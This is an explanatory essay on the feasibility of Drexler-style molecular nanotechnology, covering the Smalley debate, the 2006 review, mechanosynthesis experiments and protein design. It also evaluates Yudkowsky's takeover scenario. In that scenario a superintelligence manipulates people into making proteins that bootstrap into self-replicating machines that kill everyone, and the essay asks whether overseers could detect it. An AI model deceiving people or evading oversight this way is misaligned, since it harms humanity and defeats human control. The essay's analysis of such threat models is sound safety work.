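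Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, bring molecules together in the right positions without holding every atom separately, and so do ribosomes. The atoms in a reacting molecule mostly stay in place because they are bonded to one another.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he said that enzymes work only in water, so an assembler that used them could never make steel or a silicon crystal. His claim about water was too strong, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in nearly dry organic solvents. Drexler had also accepted in 1981 that protein machines would need water, which was why he proposed a second generation of machines without proteins.

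In his second letter, Drexler described a factory with conveyors, positioning devices and computers, but no enzymes. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and compared it to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions could work reliably.

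Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers. Smalley's last objection was harder to answer, because *Nanosystems* could give reasons to expect enough reliable reactions but could not demonstrate them, and neither man could settle the question by writing letters.

### What the 2006 review found

In December 2003, the US Congress passed a law calling for a study of whether molecular self-assembly could work as a manufacturing method. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves, as water molecules do in an ice crystal. The National Research Council committee that did the study concluded in *A Matter of Size* (2006) that self-assembly was feasible for making materials and fairly simple devices. It also went beyond its instructions and considered machines that could build complex objects with molecular precision.

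Its members explained that simple self-assembly would not be enough because it has no way to correct mistakes, and mistakes add up. If each part has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, an object with a million parts has a 37% chance of being perfect, and one with a billion parts has almost no chance.

The committee said that theorists could calculate speeds, error rates and energy efficiency for Drexler's machines, but that the values people could eventually achieve "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The arguments used accepted science, but hardly any experiments had tested the main ideas. Researchers can calculate that a structure would be stable without knowing how to build it. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

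The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space with rockets, and to studies of elevators into space. A rocket put the first satellite into orbit in 1957, while nobody has built a space elevator. The review therefore does not support a confident answer either way, and it makes Smalley's "never" look overconfident, although he was a leading expert in a closely related field.

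### Diamond in a simulation and in a laboratory

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle tried to move from theory to experiments. They began the work informally in 2000, and it grew into the Nanofactory Collaboration. They aimed to build a desktop factory made of diamond-like materials. According to the collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, by 2007 they had calculated 65 sequences of reactions using nine tools, including the reactions to make and recharge the tools.

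In 2023 titotal reviewed this work in detail. In one paper, published in 2004, Freitas, Merkle and two colleagues simulated a tool that used two germanium atoms to hold a pair of carbon atoms and place it on a diamond surface. When the tool came down, the carbon bonded to the diamond, and the energy fell by about 3 electronvolts. Pulling the tool away then took about 5 electronvolts, which a machine could supply. But the pair could come away with the tool, and this outcome had about 1 electronvolt less energy than leaving the pair on the surface.

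In the simulation, the germanium tool left its carbon behind in only one of five runs. A similar tool with silicon atoms failed every time. One success in five runs is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 4% to 62%. The calculations also showed that if two tools met, they could stick together, or one could pull hydrogen off the other and become useless.

A later paper claimed that a better simulation showed the germanium tool working every time. titotal found this odd, because a system usually ends up in the state with less energy. A commenter answered that vibrations might be the reason, since they can favour a state that looks less stable on bond energy alone. The result also depends on which bond breaks first as the tool moves away. Experts who agreed on the equations still disagreed about the result for one pair of atoms.

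Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had publicly criticised Drexler's ideas, agreed to test some of them. He received about $3 million for a five-year project that began in October 2008, but after ten months his team gave up on diamond. The simulations had not included the problem of imaging the surface, which experimenters must do to check whether a tool has placed an atom. As far as titotal could find, only one group had ever managed to image the relevant diamond surface. Moriarty's team switched to silicon and used a tool to flip pairs of atoms back and forth mechanically.

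The collaboration had hoped to have commercial factories by 2030. In 2023 titotal called research on diamond mechanosynthesis "fairly dead" and guessed that factories like Drexler's were at least 60 years away at the current pace, if they were possible at all. But titotal also thought a new technique might revive the field, and a commenter knew of at least two private companies still working in it.

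### Carbon pairs on silicon

One company, CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, has since made considerable progress. It belongs to a firm that prints banknotes, and it also has funding from the Canadian government. Freitas and Merkle coauthored its main papers, according to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*.

The company's researchers began by changing the microscope. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures the tiny current that flows across the gap. It can also move atoms, but experimenters often do not know how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem. The team fixes tall molecules to a silicon surface and uses them as the tips, while the workpiece, a flat piece of silicon, moves above them. Chemists can make the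 molecules identical, so the experimenters know which atoms are at the end.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used this method to place pairs of carbon atoms at 4 kelvin (−269°C). Hydrogen covered the silicon workpiece and kept it from reacting, so they first removed two hydrogen atoms to leave two reactive spots. Each tool was a molecule in which a germanium atom held a pair of carbon atoms capped with an iodine atom. They removed the iodine, turned off the voltage so that no current could drive the reaction, and lowered the workpiece onto the tool. The carbon bonded to the silicon, and when they pulled the workpiece away, the bond between germanium and carbon broke, leaving the pair on the workpiece.

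The team approached in small steps, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper each time and taking an image after each step to see whether anything had changed. They repeated four operations many times:

| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a pair of carbon atoms | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Placing a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extending one pair into a chain of four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
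| Extending the other pair in the same way | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Their largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs. The pairs stayed in place for days or weeks at that temperature.

The experiments answer part of Smalley's objection. A sticky tool can let go in the right place more than 90% of the time, without a finger for every atom. But he was right that pushing is not enough. On bare silicon without prepared spots, the same kind of tool leaves its carbon in many arrangements. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) reports that it can also pull a silicon atom out of the workpiece. On the prepared surface, the tool probably pulled out a silicon atom only once in 351 attempts.

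This success would have been hard to predict from the bond strengths. In a calculation on simplified molecules, Cowie and colleagues found that the bond they needed to break was about 1% stronger than the one they needed to keep. A fuller simulation reproduced the transfer, but the repeated experiments showed how reliable it was. A designer with only a computer would have had less basis for confidence, for the same reason that exact calculations fail for most materials.

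These results are very far from an assembler. At a 93% success rate per step, the chance of completing nine steps without a mistake is about 52%, and the chance of completing 100 is about one in 1,400. The team can see mistakes and start again somewhere else, but a factory that places billions of atoms would need far lower error rates or automatic correction. The workpiece was silicon rather than diamond, each tool carried only one pair, and the equipment made no copies of itself or its tools. The results also come from the company's own preprints.

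Even so, titotal's description of the field was out of date within three years. The team avoided the difficulty with diamond by using a different surface and a different kind of microscope, and a superintelligence might have done the same.

### Nanotechnology as a lower bound

In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky uses nanotechnology to illustrate how a superintelligence could overpower humanity without relying on human industry. In his scenario, the AI designs proteins and gets people to make and combine them without knowing what they are for. The proteins form simple machinery that builds better machinery, and eventually what he calls "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that copy themselves and kill everyone. Scientists did not use this phrase, which Yudkowsky coined in 2021, as far as titotal could find. Most chemists use "diamondoid" for a family of small, cage-shaped hydrocarbons, while Freitas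 and Merkle apply it to almost any very stiff material with strong bonds.

Yudkowsky calls the scenario a lower bound, not a prediction that a superintelligence would use this method. He argues that people have already analysed such machines well enough to see that physics allows them, so a superintelligence could do at least this much and would probably find something better. A lower bound is useful because it does not require guessing the AI's actual plan.

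The argument works only if people have good evidence for the bound. Bacteria show that molecular machines can copy themselves using materials from their surroundings. Machines made of diamond-like materials are much less certain. The calculations suggest some would be stable, but the 2006 committee did not think anyone could reliably predict how fast or how accurately they would work. Yudkowsky describes them as clearly attainable, which goes further than the committee did.

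His scenario also needs a way to get from proteins to stiff machines, preferably without many failed attempts. titotal doubts that a wobbly biological machine could hold a tool better than a computer-controlled microscope can. The stiffness calculation supports this doubt, because a tool on a soft arm often ends up in the wrong place. Drexler thought designers could compensate by choosing suitable reactions and checking the results, but nobody has built a protein machine that makes parts for a stiffer one.

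Because people have already described this scenario, evaluators can look for it, which they could not do with a truly unknown fact. titotal thinks they would have a very good chance of noticing and stopping an AI that tried to build such machines, because it would depend on people for equipment, samples and repairs. Another reader replied that an AI might wait months for its simulations if nobody noticed them.

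### What protein design can do now

Yudkowsky remembers critics asking how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold without a computer the size of a planet. Their doubt seemed reasonable. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, far too many to check one by one.

In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in an international competition about as accurately as laboratory measurements. It used patterns learned from roughly 170,000 measured structures and from the sequences of related proteins, rather than checking every possible shape. Yudkowsky says people make the objection less often now.

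He is right about the objection, because people had treated the difficulty of one method as the difficulty of the problem. But AlphaFold is weaker evidence that an AI could master a kind of chemistry with few measurements to learn from. No collection of mechanosynthetic reactions is comparable to AlphaFold's training data. Cowie and colleagues recorded 351 attempts at four operations.

Researchers can now also design proteins, which matters more for Drexler's plan. In 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington made a protein with a shape nobody had seen in nature. In 2023 the group introduced RFdiffusion, a program that works rather like an AI image generator. It starts with a random arrangement of points and refines it into a possible protein shape. Another program then chooses a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape. In tests on five targets, roughly one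 in five of the designs attached to its target, whereas earlier methods often needed thousands of attempts.

Designers have also made new enzymes, although the best natural ones are usually far more efficient. Companies are turning designed proteins into products. *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), a newsletter about molecular nanotechnology, mentions a new company, Skape Bio, which plans to sell small designed proteins that act on receptors, the molecules through which cells receive signals.

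Molecular machines are harder to design than single proteins. In 2022 Baker's group designed protein rings that fitted around protein axles and could turn. But heat moved the rings back and forth at random, and no motor drove them in one direction. A useful machine also needs parts that move at the right time and do not react with the wrong molecules, and predicting the shape of each part does not guarantee either.

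In 1981 Drexler said that sceptics would have to deny one of three things: that people could design proteins, that proteins could form complex machines, or that protein machines could build a second generation. People can now design proteins. Cells show that proteins can form complex machines, though designers have made only simple ones. The third claim is still untested.

### If the example fails

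Readers of titotal's review disagreed about what it meant for the wider danger from AI. One complained that we can learn little about a superintelligence from the difficulties of human researchers. titotal replied that the review was about one proposed method, not the whole case for worrying about AI, and that physical difficulties matter to anyone building something. Another reader thought that an AI would not need diamond because it could use engineered bacteria instead.

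This reply led to an argument about changing examples. One commenter imagined Alice, who repeatedly says that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are fine, Alice says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The commenter thought that she may be right, but that people should trust her prediction somewhat less, especially if the boilers had been her main example for years.

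An opponent said that the comparison left out the real claim, which was that a skilled saboteur was on board. An exploding boiler was only one suggestion for how he might sink the ship, and if it were impossible, he could still try something else. The first commenter answered that people choose examples because they seem especially clear. If ten of the clearest examples failed, confidence in the saboteur's ability should fall, so the failure of one should reduce it a little.

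Bayes' rule shows what they disagree about. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the general claim that a superintelligence could use new technology to overpower humanity. Suppose also that the nanotechnology example would fail 70% of the time if the claim were true, because the AI might need a different method, and 90% of the time if it were false. After a failure, the chance that the claim is true becomes

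(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 44%

So one failure reduces the chance from 50% to 44%, and ten independent failures would reduce it to about 7%. In practice the failures would not be independent, because one mistaken assumption about chemistry could ruin several examples at once, so the probability would fall less. The commenter who defended the saboteur theory in effect thinks failure is almost equally likely whether the general claim is true or false, and on that view the probability should hardly change.

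With the same numbers, the chance would rise from 50% to 75% if the example succeeded. Anyone who says that a failed example would not matter must also accept that a successful one would not matter. Yudkowsky cannot count AlphaFold in favour of his view while dismissing every failure of nanotechnology as irrelevant, and his critics cannot count those failures against his view while dismissing AlphaFold.

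How much a failure matters also depends on its cause. A proof that heat or unwanted reactions must ruin every such machine would show that a superintelligence could not build one either. One small team's decision to stop working on diamond after ten months is much weaker evidence, because a superintelligence might have had better ideas or more equipment. So far nobody has found a physical law that rules out Drexler's machines or come close to building one.
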